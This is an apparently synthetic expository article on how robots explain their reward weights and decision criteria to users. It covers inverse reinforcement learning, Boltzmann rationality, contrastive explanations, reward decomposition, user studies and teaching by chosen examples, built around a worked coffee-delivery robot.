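# How robots explain their decision criteria to users, and how explanations are fitted to the listener

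## What a robot's decision criteria are and why behaviour does not reveal them

Robots that work near people constantly trade one goal against another. A delivery robot saves time by passing close to a pedestrian, and a care robot that hurries to one resident may leave another waiting. A robot's *decision criteria* are the considerations it weighs when it chooses an action and the importance it gives each one. The people around the robot see the action but have to guess which considerations led to it and how much each one mattered.

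Researchers in robot explanation study how a robot can convey its criteria through words, pictures or behaviour chosen for the purpose, and how it can suit the explanation to the person receiving it. Other researchers study the reverse problem of estimating what a person values from what the person does. Both groups use the same few mathematical methods, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that bring it a high reward.

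### States, features and weights

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee across a room with people in it. Its *state* describes everything that matters to the task at one moment: where the robot is, how far the cup tilts, and where the people stand. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state, such as rolling forward or turning left. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The robot's *trajectory* is the sequence of states it passes through as it follows its policy from the door to the table.

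A *feature* is a measurable aspect of behaviour that a criterion refers to. "Keep away from people" is a criterion, and the distance between the robot and the nearest person is a feature. Each feature has a *weight*, a number that sets how much the feature counts in the robot's choice. The *reward function* combines the two into a single score for a course of action. In its simplest and most common form it is a weighted sum:

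R = w1 f1 + w2 f2 + ... + wk fk

Here f1 to fk are the features and w1 to wk their weights. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) adds the features up over all the states of a trajectory, so that each trajectory gets one score and the robot can compare them. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) points out that a plain sum loses no generality, because a feature can be as complicated as the designer likes. The difficulty is then in defining the features, which an engineer has to write or a program has to learn.

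### Two routes across the room

Suppose the coffee robot can take either of two routes to the table. It scores each route from 0 to 1 on two features, speed and clearance from people, with higher being better. The weight on speed is w and the weight on clearance is 1 − w.

| Route | Speed | Clearance | Reward | Reward if w = 0.1 | Reward if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.6w | 0.36 | 0.60 |
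| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5w | 0.85 | 0.65 |

The robot takes B when 0.9 − 0.5w is greater than 0.3 + 0.6w, that is, when w is below about 0.545. Someone who sees it take B therefore learns only that w is between 0 and about 0.545. A robot that gives speed little weight (w = 0.1) takes the same path as one that weights speed and clearance equally (w = 0.5).

The watcher can even get the order of the criteria wrong. At w = 0.52, the robot gives speed more weight than clearance, but it still takes the careful-looking route, B, because B gains 0.6 in clearance and loses only 0.5 in speed. Seeing it take the longer route, the watcher could naturally but wrongly infer that it puts more weight on people than on time.

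This matters when the robot has to cross a different room. Suppose that in a second room, route C scores 0.8 for speed and 0.5 for clearance, and route D scores 0.3 and 0.8. The preferred route now changes at w = 0.375, so the robot with w = 0.1 takes D and the robot with w = 0.5 takes C. The second robot passes much closer to people than a user who had watched it in the first room might expect.

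Driving behaviour can also fail to reveal a robot's decision criteria. Huang and colleagues describe an autonomous car on an empty highway, which holds the speed limit and stays in its lane whatever trade-off it makes between efficiency and distance from other cars. A passenger could ride in it for hours, learn almost nothing about how it merges in traffic, and then be startled when it brakes hard to slot in behind another car. In some other situations, different trade-offs lead to different behaviour, and a robot can seek out those situations to show a user what it is optimising.

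### Reading weights back from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to recover a reward function from observed behaviour, which may be given as a policy or as some trajectories. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward is given and the task is to find a good policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for the inverse problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They named the key difficulty "degeneracy", because a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal.

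*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why behaviour does not identify a robot's reward function. First, a reward function that gives every action the same score makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever was observed. Second, multiplying a reward function by a positive number changes no choice. Third, the same behaviour may be optimal under two quite different reward functions. The first two cannot arise in the coffee example, because the weights add up to one and the routes differ on both features. The ambiguity between 0.1 and 0.5 is of the third kind, and observing more trips through the same room does not resolve it.

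How much it matters that a robot has inferred the wrong reward depends on what the inference is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a wrong reward is acceptable if the robot only has to imitate a demonstrator and imitates them well. If the aim is to learn what the person really wants, the wrong reward is a failure even when it reproduces every demonstration.

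Human demonstrations add another source of ambiguity. Merker and colleagues describe a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, while the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell from these demonstrations whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy to attend to it. The researchers' model gives each feature a weight and an attention level, and only their product affects the person's behaviour, so a value near zero for either produces the same erratic distances.

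People who watch robots also face the inverse problem. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) treats a person's guess about a robot's goals and weights as the reverse of the calculation that a robot runs on a person. However, Huang and colleagues stress that human observers have no access to exact positions and cannot reliably tell a perfect trajectory from a very slightly worse one. A human observer will therefore probably have an even vaguer range of weights than the 0 to 0.545 that the arithmetic allows.

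### The noisily rational choice model

To get from choices back to weights, one needs an assumption about how weights produce choices. So far the assumption has been that the chooser always takes the highest-scoring option. For people that is plainly too strong, since they get distracted and misjudge distances. The usual replacement is the *noisily rational* model, which much of the literature calls Boltzmann rationality. A person is more likely to choose an option the higher its reward, but any option can happen:

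P(choice) is proportional to exp(β × reward of that choice)

Dividing this expression by its sum over all the options turns it into a probability. The number β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), choice is completely random at β = 0, and as β grows without limit, the person always takes the best option.

Suppose a person carries the coffee while the robot watches, and β = 5. If the person's weight on speed, w, is 0.1, route B beats route A by 0.49, and the probability of choosing B is 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × 0.49)), or about 0.92. If w is 0.5, the margin shrinks to 0.05 and the probability falls to about 0.56. Suppose also that the robot initially considered the two weights equally likely, and the person takes B. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, the probability that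 w = 0.1 rises from 0.5 to 0.92 / (0.92 + 0.56), or about 0.62. After three trips by route B, it is about 0.81. Under this model, a person's consistency is evidence of how strong their preference is, which the all-or-nothing version cannot provide.

The same calculation gives a badly wrong answer when the robot's choices are not noisy. A robot with w = 0.5 that always takes the best-scoring route will take B ten times out of ten. After those ten choices, a watcher who assumed β = 5 would be more than 99% sure that the weight was 0.1.

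*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the formula applies to many kinds of human feedback. Applying it requires the set of options the person was choosing from and a rule that translates each option into robot behaviour. The options are explicit when a user is asked to compare two trajectories, but implicit when a user hits the off switch. In that case, the robot can treat the press as a choice to stop it rather than let it carry on with what it was about to do. Pushing the arm aside or giving a spoken instruction can be interpreted in the same way. However, the robot may misinterpret a choice if it assumes the wrong set of options. For example, if a user takes route B because a chair blocks route A, a robot that assumes both routes were open may infer a preference about speed that the user never expressed.

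The model is a crude description of people, and its users know this. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), on the training of language models from people's comparisons of their outputs, still calls it the standard model of human decision-making. The paper criticises researchers for usually fixing a single β for all feedback, as if people were equally reliable on every question. Skalse and Abate list systematic departures that no value of β captures: people discount the future differently from how the algorithms assume, and they are sensitive to risk, while most algorithms treat them as risk-neutral. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the chooser led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. The accuracy of an estimate of someone's weights therefore depends on how well the model describes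 the way people choose.

### Explanation as communication with a listener

Since a robot's behaviour does not show how much weight it gives each criterion, the robot has reason to add an explanation. Its content should depend on how people take in explanations. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) is the main reference on this subject and surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller criticised the people who built explainable systems for relying mostly on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. Three of the survey's findings have since shaped the work on robots.

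People's explanations are *contrastive*. Someone who asks why something happened nearly always wants to know why it happened instead of what they expected. Researchers call the event the *fact* and the expected alternative the *foil*. Miller's example is "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The answer "because she was hot" works if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well. For the coffee robot, the answer to "why B rather than A?" is that A is quicker but passes close to people, and B's extra clearance outweighs the lost time. A user who had expected the robot to wait until the room emptied needs a different answer. Users often leave the foil unspoken, so the robot may have to infer it.

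Explanations are also *selective*. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event and are good at picking one or two causes as the explanation. Adding more can do harm. Miller reports an experiment by Tetlock and Boettger in which participants predicted the grades of a student who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Irrelevant facts about the student pulled the predictions towards the middle, as though participants gave the useful fact less weight. A robot that lists all twenty of its features may well leave its user less informed than one that mentions two.

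Finally, explanations are *social*. Miller quotes the psychologist Denis Hilton: "Someone explains something to someone." Explaining without regard to the listener leaves out one of these three parts. In a study by Slugoski and colleagues, participants read a police report about George, who had been charged with assault after a school fight. Each then explained the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants tailored their explanations to the partner by choosing causes they thought the partner didn't already know.

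All of this evidence is about people explaining things to each other. Miller argues that it should carry over to machines, partly because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in human terms. That is plausible, but it needs testing on robots.

Fitting an explanation to a listener requires some representation of what the listener already thinks. A user's *mental model* of a robot is the user's picture of its information, priorities and abilities, any of which the user may have wrong. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user of a wheelchair-mounted robot arm who asks why the robot cannot grasp the greenish cup. The user assumes that the robot has registered the cup, but it has not. This mistake is about the robot's information, not the weights it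 gives its criteria. A user who expects the coffee robot to take route D when it will take C is mistaken about its priorities. Correcting that mistake does not require algebra, since Huang and colleagues ask only that users understand the trade-offs qualitatively, well enough to anticipate what the robot will do.

*Theory of mind* is the ability to represent what another agent believes and wants, including what it believes about oneself. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) retells a story that psychologists often use to test for this ability. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the toy to a box. A child who says that Sally will look in the basket can represent a belief that the child knows to be false. Robots need a similar ability. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) describes how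 robots that infer a user's mental state can adapt their explanations to it. To explain its decision criteria, a robot most needs to estimate what the user thinks the robot is trying to achieve.

### Three sets of weights

Once the robot is supposed to act on the user's values and has to learn them, there are three sets of weights in play. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, set them out for a game in which a user directs a team of robot scouts:

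- the user's own weights;
- the robot's estimate of the user's weights, which it acts on;
- the user's estimate of the weights the robot is acting on.

In the coffee robot example, the user's own weight on speed is 0.2, but the robot has estimated it at 0.5. The user sees the robot take route B, which the user would also have taken, and so assumes that the robot is using 0.2 too. When the robot asks whether B was right, the user says yes. From that answer the robot can infer only that the user's weight is below 0.545, which is consistent with its estimate, so it keeps the estimate at 0.5. Neither has any sign of the error until the robot enters the second room and takes route C, which passes close to someone.

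An explanation would have exposed the problem earlier. If the robot had told the user that it was weighting speed and clearance equally, the user's estimate of its weight on speed would have risen from 0.2 to 0.5. The user would then have understood the robot's priorities, but those priorities would still have been wrong. The robot needs feedback to correct them. The user might say that clearance matters much more, or reject route C in favour of D. Rejecting C would show the robot that the weight on speed should be below 0.375, which would force it to revise its own.

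Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, argue that users teach a robot best when they choose actions for what the robot will learn from them, which requires keeping track of what the robot currently believes. Most people may be unable to do this unaided over a long interaction. A robot that reports its beliefs spares users this effort and lets them direct corrections at the beliefs that are wrong. Sanneman and Shah offered this as the motivation for an experiment they were still planning, so in 2021 it was a reasonable conjecture without supporting data.

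The scheme also assumes that the user and the robot use the same features to judge behaviour. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and leave to future work how the two might agree on which features matter. If the user minds motor noise near a sleeping child and the robot has no feature for noise, the robot cannot learn what the user wants by adjusting its weights on speed and clearance.

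## What a robot can say about its criteria

When a user asks the coffee robot why it took route B, the robot could state its weights, split each route's score into parts, compare B with the route it rejected, give its chance of success, or name a goal or a belief. Each answer requires a different calculation and lets the user predict different things about what the robot will do next.

### Stating the weights

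The most direct way for a robot to explain its criteria is to list their weights. This requires no extra computation, since the robot already uses these numbers to choose. In principle, the user can work out every later choice from them. For example, someone who knows that the weight on speed is 0.5 rather than 0.1 can calculate that the robot will take route C in the second room.

The user also needs each route's scores, which someone standing in a doorway doesn't have. The weights also depend on the units. The coffee robot scores both features from 0 to 1, but a designer could have measured travel time in seconds and distance in centimetres. The robot would then need very different weights to behave in the same way, so a user couldn't learn its priorities by comparing the two numbers. An exchange rate, such as "I will spend up to ten extra seconds to stay half a metre further away", avoids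 this problem because it means the same thing whatever units the robot uses internally.

Even when a robot behaves correctly, a statement of its weights can reveal a mistake. *Explanation-guided reward alignment* gives the example of an autonomous car whose training data included dogs only when people were with them. The car can behave correctly around a person walking a dog, but if it has to explain the reward it assigns to that scene, the explanation shows a low weight on dogs. The car might therefore make a mistake when a dog is alone.

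The coffee robot could go wrong in the same way if everyone in its training rooms was sitting down. Distance from people and distance from chairs would then rise and fall together, and only the sum of their weights would affect the route. The robot would take the same route whether all of that weight was on people or on chairs, and the difference would show only when someone stood up and moved away from their chair.

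Lists of weights work badly when there are many features or when the features have no everyday names. A robot that learns its features from camera images may learn some that match no word its user knows, and telling the user that one of these has a weight of 0.3 is pointless. If the features have names but there are twenty of them, the robot can use an *abstraction*, which groups related features, as in "people's comfort counts for more than efficiency". This is easier to remember, but it leaves out the trade-offs inside each group, so the user can't tell whether the robot would choose a quiet route close to people or a noisier one further away.

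### Breaking a score into its parts

A robot trained by reinforcement learning usually chooses actions by their *Q-values*. An action's Q-value in a given state is the robot's estimate of the total future reward if it takes that action. Comparing two Q-values shows how strongly the robot favours one action over the other, but doesn't show the reasons for that preference.

*Reward decomposition* splits the Q-value up. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, describe how it works. The designer sorts rewards into meaningful types, and the robot learns a separate Q-value for each type. The overall Q-value is their sum:

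Q(s, a) = Q1(s, a) + Q2(s, a) + ... + Qk(s, a)

Here s is the state, a is the action and k is the number of types. A display can show each part as a bar, so that a user can compare two actions bar by bar. For the coffee robot, if each route counts as a single action, the parts are just weight times feature score. This is how route B compares with route A at three different weights:

| Weight on speed | What B loses on speed | What B gains on clearance | B's lead over A |
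|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

All three robots take the same route, but their bars look very different. With a weight of 0.1, the decision was easy. With a weight of 0.5, it was so close that the robot would have chosen route A if that route had been slightly quicker. A user who sees this has good reason to expect different behaviour in another room.

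The last row shows that the bars, like the route itself, can mislead a user about priorities. Speed has the larger weight, but clearance has the longer bar, because each bar's length is the weight multiplied by the difference between these routes' scores on that feature. The bars explain one decision well, but the user has to divide out the feature scores to recover the criteria.

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports two user studies in which reward decomposition was more useful for identifying agents' priorities than a summary of their behaviour in decisive states. When the agents' preferences differed only slightly, adding the summary to reward decomposition improved participants' understanding.

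The parts are also only the robot's estimates, and training can distort them. Anderson and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple strategy game where it lost points for damaging friendly units. The finished agent appeared never to attack a friend if it had any other option, yet its bars showed heavy predicted penalties for friendly damage, even for many attacks on enemies. This happened because the training method estimated values while the agent was still making random exploratory moves, some of which hit friends. A coffee robot that had bumped into people during training could likewise show a long negative bar for collisions on a route it now drives safely.

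### Contrasting the plan with a rejected one

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, turn Miller's finding that explanations are contrastive into a formal requirement. When a user asks "why this plan?" or "why not that one?", the explanation must let the user verify either that the alternative doesn't solve the problem or that the chosen plan is at least as good. If the question doesn't pick out a single alternative, the robot has to decide which ones to discuss. For example, "Why didn't you go past the window?" refers to every route that passes the window, and a bare "why this plan?" refers to every other plan.

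*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) describes a robot that explains its plan by comparing it with alternative plans. For each criterion, the robot looks for a plan that does better on that criterion while giving up as little as possible on the others. If there is none, it reports that its own plan is already the best possible on that criterion. If there is one, it fills in a template with the gain, the loss and its reason for rejecting the alternative. A coffee robot might say something like: "I could gain 0.5 on speed by taking route A instead. However, this would lose 0.6 on clearance. I decided against it because the extra speed is not worth the lost clearance."

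This takes much more computation than listing weights, because the robot has to solve a new planning problem for each criterion. The robot also needs a minimum size for the improvement, or it may contrast its plan with an almost identical one.

The designer also has to supply the vocabulary, and some features are hard to express as meaningful numbers. In Sukkerd and colleagues' example, a total intrusiveness of 4.5 means nothing to a user, so the robot instead says that it will be not intrusive at five locations and somewhat intrusive at two.

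A contrast gives less information about the weights than it may appear to. It usefully tells the user the scores and the alternative, but the robot's refusal to give up 0.6 of clearance for 0.5 of speed implies only what its choice of route B already did, that the weight on speed is below about 0.545. A second contrast can narrow the range. If the robot also rejected a third route scoring 0.7 on both features, its weight on speed would have to be below 0.4.

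Sukkerd and colleagues tested their contrasts on 99 people recruited online. Each participant saw maps of a building with a route proposed by a delivery robot, which had to balance travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. The researchers gave participants priorities, expressed as prices such as $1 per second of travel time, and asked whether the route was the best available at those prices. It was in half of the scenarios, and in the other half the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route and its totals, and 50 participants also received contrasts with up to three alternatives.

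The odds of a correct judgement were 3.8 times as high with the contrasts (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). In the paper's discussion, this is wrongly described as people being 3.8 times as likely to be right. For a typical participant and map, the fitted model implies that the contrasts raised the chance of a correct judgement from about 68% to 89% when the robot's priorities matched the participant's, and from about 44%, slightly worse than chance, to 75% when they didn't.

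Some of that gain may have little to do with understanding the robot. The contrasts gave participants alternatives with the gains and losses already worked out, and participants could use a calculator to evaluate them. The control group had to come up with alternatives from the map. Still, a real user deciding whether to overrule a robot faces much the same problem, and would presumably find the list useful.

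### Giving the probability of success

Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, start from the fact that Q-values mean nothing to most people. They see no point in telling a user that a robot went left because the Q-value of going left was −0.181. They would have it report that going left has a 73.6% chance of reaching the goal, and they offer three ways to get such a number:

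- The robot remembers every action it took in training and divides the number of times an action was part of a successful attempt by the number of times it took that action at all. The memory needed keeps growing as training goes on.
- The robot learns the probability alongside its Q-values, in a second table that records only success and ignores delay. This needs twice the memory, but no more.
- The robot converts the Q-value directly, with the formula P ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ log10(Q/R) + 1), cut off at 0 and 1. Here R is the reward for finishing the task and σ is the amount of randomness in the robot's movements. This needs no extra memory.

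The three methods gave similar numbers in simulation, but the formula presents distance from the goal as if it were risk. Robots usually discount future rewards, so a Q-value shrinks with every step between the robot and its goal. Cruz and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9. With that factor, and with σ at zero so that every movement goes exactly as intended, a robot four steps from the goal would report a 91% chance of success, and one twenty steps away would report 54%. Cruz and colleagues chose the formula's shape to fit the results of the other two methods, which include failures from the robot's training.

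A more basic problem for the coffee robot is that the cup may have a 99% chance of reaching the table by either route, so the probability doesn't explain why the robot took B. The designer could define success more narrowly, as arriving within a minute without coming within a metre of anyone, but the trade-off would then be part of the definition, where the user is even less likely to find it.

In a user trial, *Evaluating human like explanations for robot actions* (2022) found that non-experts rated these explanations higher than raw Q-values and agreed more closely in their ratings. Q-values are a weak baseline, since they are of very little help to a layperson. Participants also preferred counterfactual explanations, which include what would have happened otherwise, to explanations of the chosen action alone. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large comparison of explanation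 methods for people working with artificial agents, also favoured counterfactuals and reported shortcomings in confidence scores. A confidence score is not quite the same as a probability of success, but both reduce a decision to one number.

### Naming a goal or a belief

Some robots run on a *belief-desire-intention* program, which stores the robot's beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. Such a robot can explain an action by looking up the entry that led to it: "I went round because I believed the man by the window was about to stand up." A robot that has only learned a reward function has no such entries, so its designer would need to add a program that constructs them.

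An explanation of this sort is easy to follow, and the user can correct a stated belief, for example if the man is actually asleep. Stated goals are less useful for predicting what the robot will do. The coffee robot with a weight of 0.1 on speed and the one with a weight of 0.5 can both truthfully report that they want to deliver the coffee quickly without disturbing anyone. The user learns from the goals which criteria exist, which is useful if they had never thought of one of them, but not what happens when the criteria conflict.

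*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) investigated what people want a household robot's explanations to contain. Participants in an online survey considered scenes in which a kitchen robot did something unexpected, said whether they would like an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six kinds of content. Such ratings are a sensible guide to what people will listen to, but a different kind of test is needed to find out whether the content helps them predict the robot's next action.

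### Testing whether the user has understood

Researchers can ask users to rank or estimate the weights, to predict what the robot will do, or to say whether they feel they understand. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) gives exact versions of the first two.

Their *feature ranking* score asks a person to put the features in order of importance. It then breaks this ranking and the true one into pairs, such as "clearance above speed", and compares the two sets of pairs:

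FR = (pairs in both rankings) / (pairs in either ranking)

Suppose the true order is clearance, speed, smoothness, and the user swaps the last two. Two ordered pairs appear in both rankings and four appear in at least one, so the score is 0.5.

Their *best demonstration* score asks the person to carry out the task as well as possible according to the reward function as the person understands it. The true reward function then scores the result:

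BD = 1 − (R_best − R_person) / (R_best − R_worst)

A person who finds the best possible route gets 1, and one who picks the worst gets 0.

The two scores can disagree completely. Suppose the coffee robot's weight on speed is 0.1 and a user thinks it is 0.4. The user correctly ranks clearance above speed and gets a perfect feature ranking score. But in the second room, with only routes C and D to choose from, the user picks C when the robot would take D, and scores 0 for the demonstration. Now suppose the weight is 0.52 and the user thinks it is 0.1. The ranking is wrong and scores 0, yet in the first room the user picks B, as the robot would, and scores 1. A prediction test therefore needs situations in which different plausible weights lead to different routes, because otherwise every user would pass.

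Real data show a similar split. Sanneman (2023), in *Transparent Value Alignment*, proposed four measures of how well a person's reward function matches a robot's and ran an experiment to validate them. A factor analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together, found two components. One was how closely the person's and robot's features and weights matched, and the other was how closely the resulting behaviours matched.

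Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, measure how well a reward function captures what a person wants by comparing the person's ranking of possible behaviours with the ranking the reward function produces. The same comparison could test whether a person understands the robot's criteria if they ranked behaviours as they thought the robot would, and they would not have to think about weights.

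Self-reports are the easiest measure to collect, but there is good reason not to rely on them alone. In the study by Sukkerd and colleagues, participants were much worse at judging routes from a robot whose priorities differed from theirs, yet they were as confident as they were about the other routes. A researcher who had asked only about confidence would have missed the difference where it mattered most.

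### How much information people can use

Sanneman and Shah published the experiment they were planning in 2021 as *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). They sorted explanations by the type of information they give about a reward function, then compared a broad range of them in scenarios with different numbers of features. Participants understood less and had a higher workload when there were more features. Giving people the reward information directly was effective at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of it raised their workload.

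Abstractions supported understanding better than every approach except direct information. In the most complex settings, participants who received them also reported less workload and rated the explanations more favourably. These results suggest that the coffee robot, with its two features, should simply state the weights. For a robot with twenty features, grouping them looks better if the user is busy. Sanneman also varied the number of tasks people had to do at once, and adds in the thesis that the grouping has to suit the domain and the person.

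Somebody has to produce those groupings, and in the 2022 study the researchers made them by hand. Sanneman and colleagues later automated the job with the *information bottleneck*, a method for compressing data while keeping what is useful for a particular prediction. It looks for the grouping Z that maximises

I(Y; Z) − β I(X; Z)

where X is the full set of features, Y is the reward, and I measures how much information two things share. The first term favours groupings from which one can work out the reward. The second penalises detail. Raising β gives fewer and coarser groups, so in principle a designer could set it to match how much a given user can take in.

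To test this, they showed people heatmaps that divided a 5 × 5 grid into between one and eight regions of similar reward, and asked them to plan a path across it. People did better on both measures of understanding when the grouping predicted the true reward more accurately. Prediction error correlated with the feature ranking score at −0.83 on one grid and −0.97 on the other, and with the best demonstration score at −0.68 and −0.63. More detailed groupings were also associated with higher workload, though this association was not statistically significant on one of the two grids taken alone.

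A second experiment used rewards attached to colours. Lower error still went with better feature rankings, but it had no significant relationship with the paths people planned. The researchers point out that the heatmap covered a colour chart rather than the grid people had to cross, so participants needed an extra step to use what they had learned. Guessing also produced the best path fairly often. If the first reason is right, people can understand a robot's criteria and still fail to work out what it will do.

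Anderson and colleagues had found signs of the same gap in 2019. They recruited 124 students who had never taken an AI course and weren't majoring in computer science, and had them follow the strategy-game agent through 14 decisions. One group saw only the agent's actions and their results. A second group also saw saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the parts of the input that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw reward bars instead of the maps, and a fourth saw both. Participants predicted each move before seeing it explained, and at the end they wrote down how they thought the agent made decisions.

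Only the group that saw both reward bars and maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). The evidence for the bars is somewhat stronger than this result suggests. Taken together, participants who saw bars, with or without maps, did significantly better than those who did not (p = 0.012). The equivalent result for maps was only marginal (p = 0.086). All eight participants who noticed the agent's exaggerated estimates of friendly damage had seen the bars.

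No group got better at predicting the agent's decisions over the session. At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and the people with neither predicted best. At one of these, someone in the group without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while people with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. At another decision, everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted wrongly, apparently because the bars didn't show how much the agent's own health affected its choice.

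The game was small and artificial, most participants were experienced players of that genre, and each had only 14 decisions to learn from. But the overload is consistent with the later finding that complete reward information raises workload, and it suggests that a robot should offer more detail when the user asks instead of displaying everything at once.

More recent studies tend to test what people can do with an explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 70 people to receive explanations or not, and tested how accurately they could recognise why an agent had failed. It measured satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately. Merker and colleagues judge explanations by how much a robot can learn from the demonstrations people give afterwards.

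*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) does something similar with a coffee-carrying robot that asks people to choose between trajectories. It measures both how well the robot recovers the true reward function from their answers and how well participants say they understood the purpose of the questions. None of these three studies repeats the 2022 comparison of weights, abstractions and other reward information, so its ranking still needs a second test. But measuring both outcomes is an improvement, because a person may understand a robot's question and still give an answer that provides little information about the reward function.

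## Showing criteria through chosen examples of behaviour

A robot can also convey its weights by showing the user well-chosen examples of its behaviour. *Algorithmic teaching*, also called machine teaching, treats the choice of examples as an optimisation problem. It uses a model of how a learner draws conclusions from examples to search for those that would bring the learner closest to the truth. Here the learner is a person who has to learn the robot's reward function.

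In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented in 2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues found that people perform a task differently when they mean to teach it than when they are simply doing it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithms also learned better from the teaching demonstrations. Unlike human teachers, the robots in the studies below behave exactly as their reward function requires and choose only the situations in which the user watches them. The advantage of this restriction is that the user never sees exaggerated behaviour that the robot wouldn't repeat in normal use.

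### How each example narrows the range

Suppose the coffee robot's weight on speed, w, is 0.5. By taking route B, it has shown the user that w is below about 0.545. The robot then shows the user a new scene with two routes, E and F. Route E scores 0.9 for speed and 0.4 for clearance, and route F scores 0.2 and 0.7. The reward is 0.4 + 0.5w for E and 0.7 − 0.5w for F, so a robot prefers E only if its w is above 0.3. This robot takes E, so the two examples leave a range from 0.3 to 0.545, about a quarter of the original range.

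Each example supplies a *half-space constraint*. To write one down, subtract the rejected route's score on each feature from the chosen route's score, multiply each difference d by the weight on that feature, and add up the results. If the robot chose the better route, the total cannot be negative:

w1 d1 + w2 d2 + ... + wk dk ≥ 0

For B over A, the differences are −0.5 on speed and 0.6 on clearance, so −0.5w + 0.6(1 − w) ≥ 0, which gives the same limit as before, w ≤ 0.545. The name comes from geometry. With three weights, the constraint's boundary is a plane that divides the space of possible weights in two, and the robot's real weights lie on one side of it.

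A demonstration's *behaviour equivalence class* is the set of reward functions under which the demonstrated behaviour would have been optimal. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rescale the weights so that their squares add up to one. With three features, every reward function is then a point on the surface of a sphere. Each constraint removes part of the surface, and the smaller the remaining area, the more informative the demonstration was.

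How much a user learns from an example also depends on what they already know. If the user had watched the robot take route C over route D in the second room, they would know that w was above 0.375, and route E would add nothing.

### Viewers who miss small differences

Huang and colleagues applied this idea to a simulated autonomous car. Their program searched 21,216 highway situations, each with three lanes and one other car, and repeatedly picked the one that would most increase the viewer's belief in the car's real weights. It could pick up to ten situations, but with a model in which viewers make perfect inferences, it stopped after one.

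This is because a car, unlike the coffee robot, can follow infinitely many slightly different paths. In the situation the program picked, every other candidate set of weights would have led to a path at least slightly different from the one the car took. That one example would be enough for a viewer who could measure the car's path exactly and calculate the best path for every candidate, but a passenger can do neither.

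The researchers therefore modelled viewers who tolerate some mismatch. For each candidate set of weights, these models measure the distance between the trajectory the viewer saw and the one those weights would have produced. Huang and colleagues tried two ways of using this distance. The viewer might reject a candidate outright if the distance exceeds a threshold, or might find it gradually less likely, in proportion to exp(−λ × distance), where λ sets how sharply belief falls. They also tried three measures of distance:

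- the difference in reward between the two trajectories, judged by the candidate's weights;
- the average physical gap between them;
- whether they follow the same broad strategy, such as merging in front of the other car or behind it.

The gradual version with the reward measure is mathematically the same as the noisily rational model, except that the noise is in the viewer's judgement and the car's choices are perfect.

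In the coffee example, a little tolerance greatly widens the range of possible weights. Suppose a viewer who sees route B keeps any weight for which route A would have been better by no more than 0.1. The upper limit then rises from 0.545 to about 0.64. The same tolerance reduces the lower limit, set by route E, from 0.3 to 0.2. Together, the two examples leave 44% of the original range instead of 25%, so the robot has good reason to show more examples.

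Huang and colleagues tested the selectors on 191 people recruited online, 161 of whom passed an attention check. After watching the car, participants saw six new situations and chose which of four trajectories matched its driving style. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted as negative if the answer was wrong, so confident mistakes lowered the score the most.

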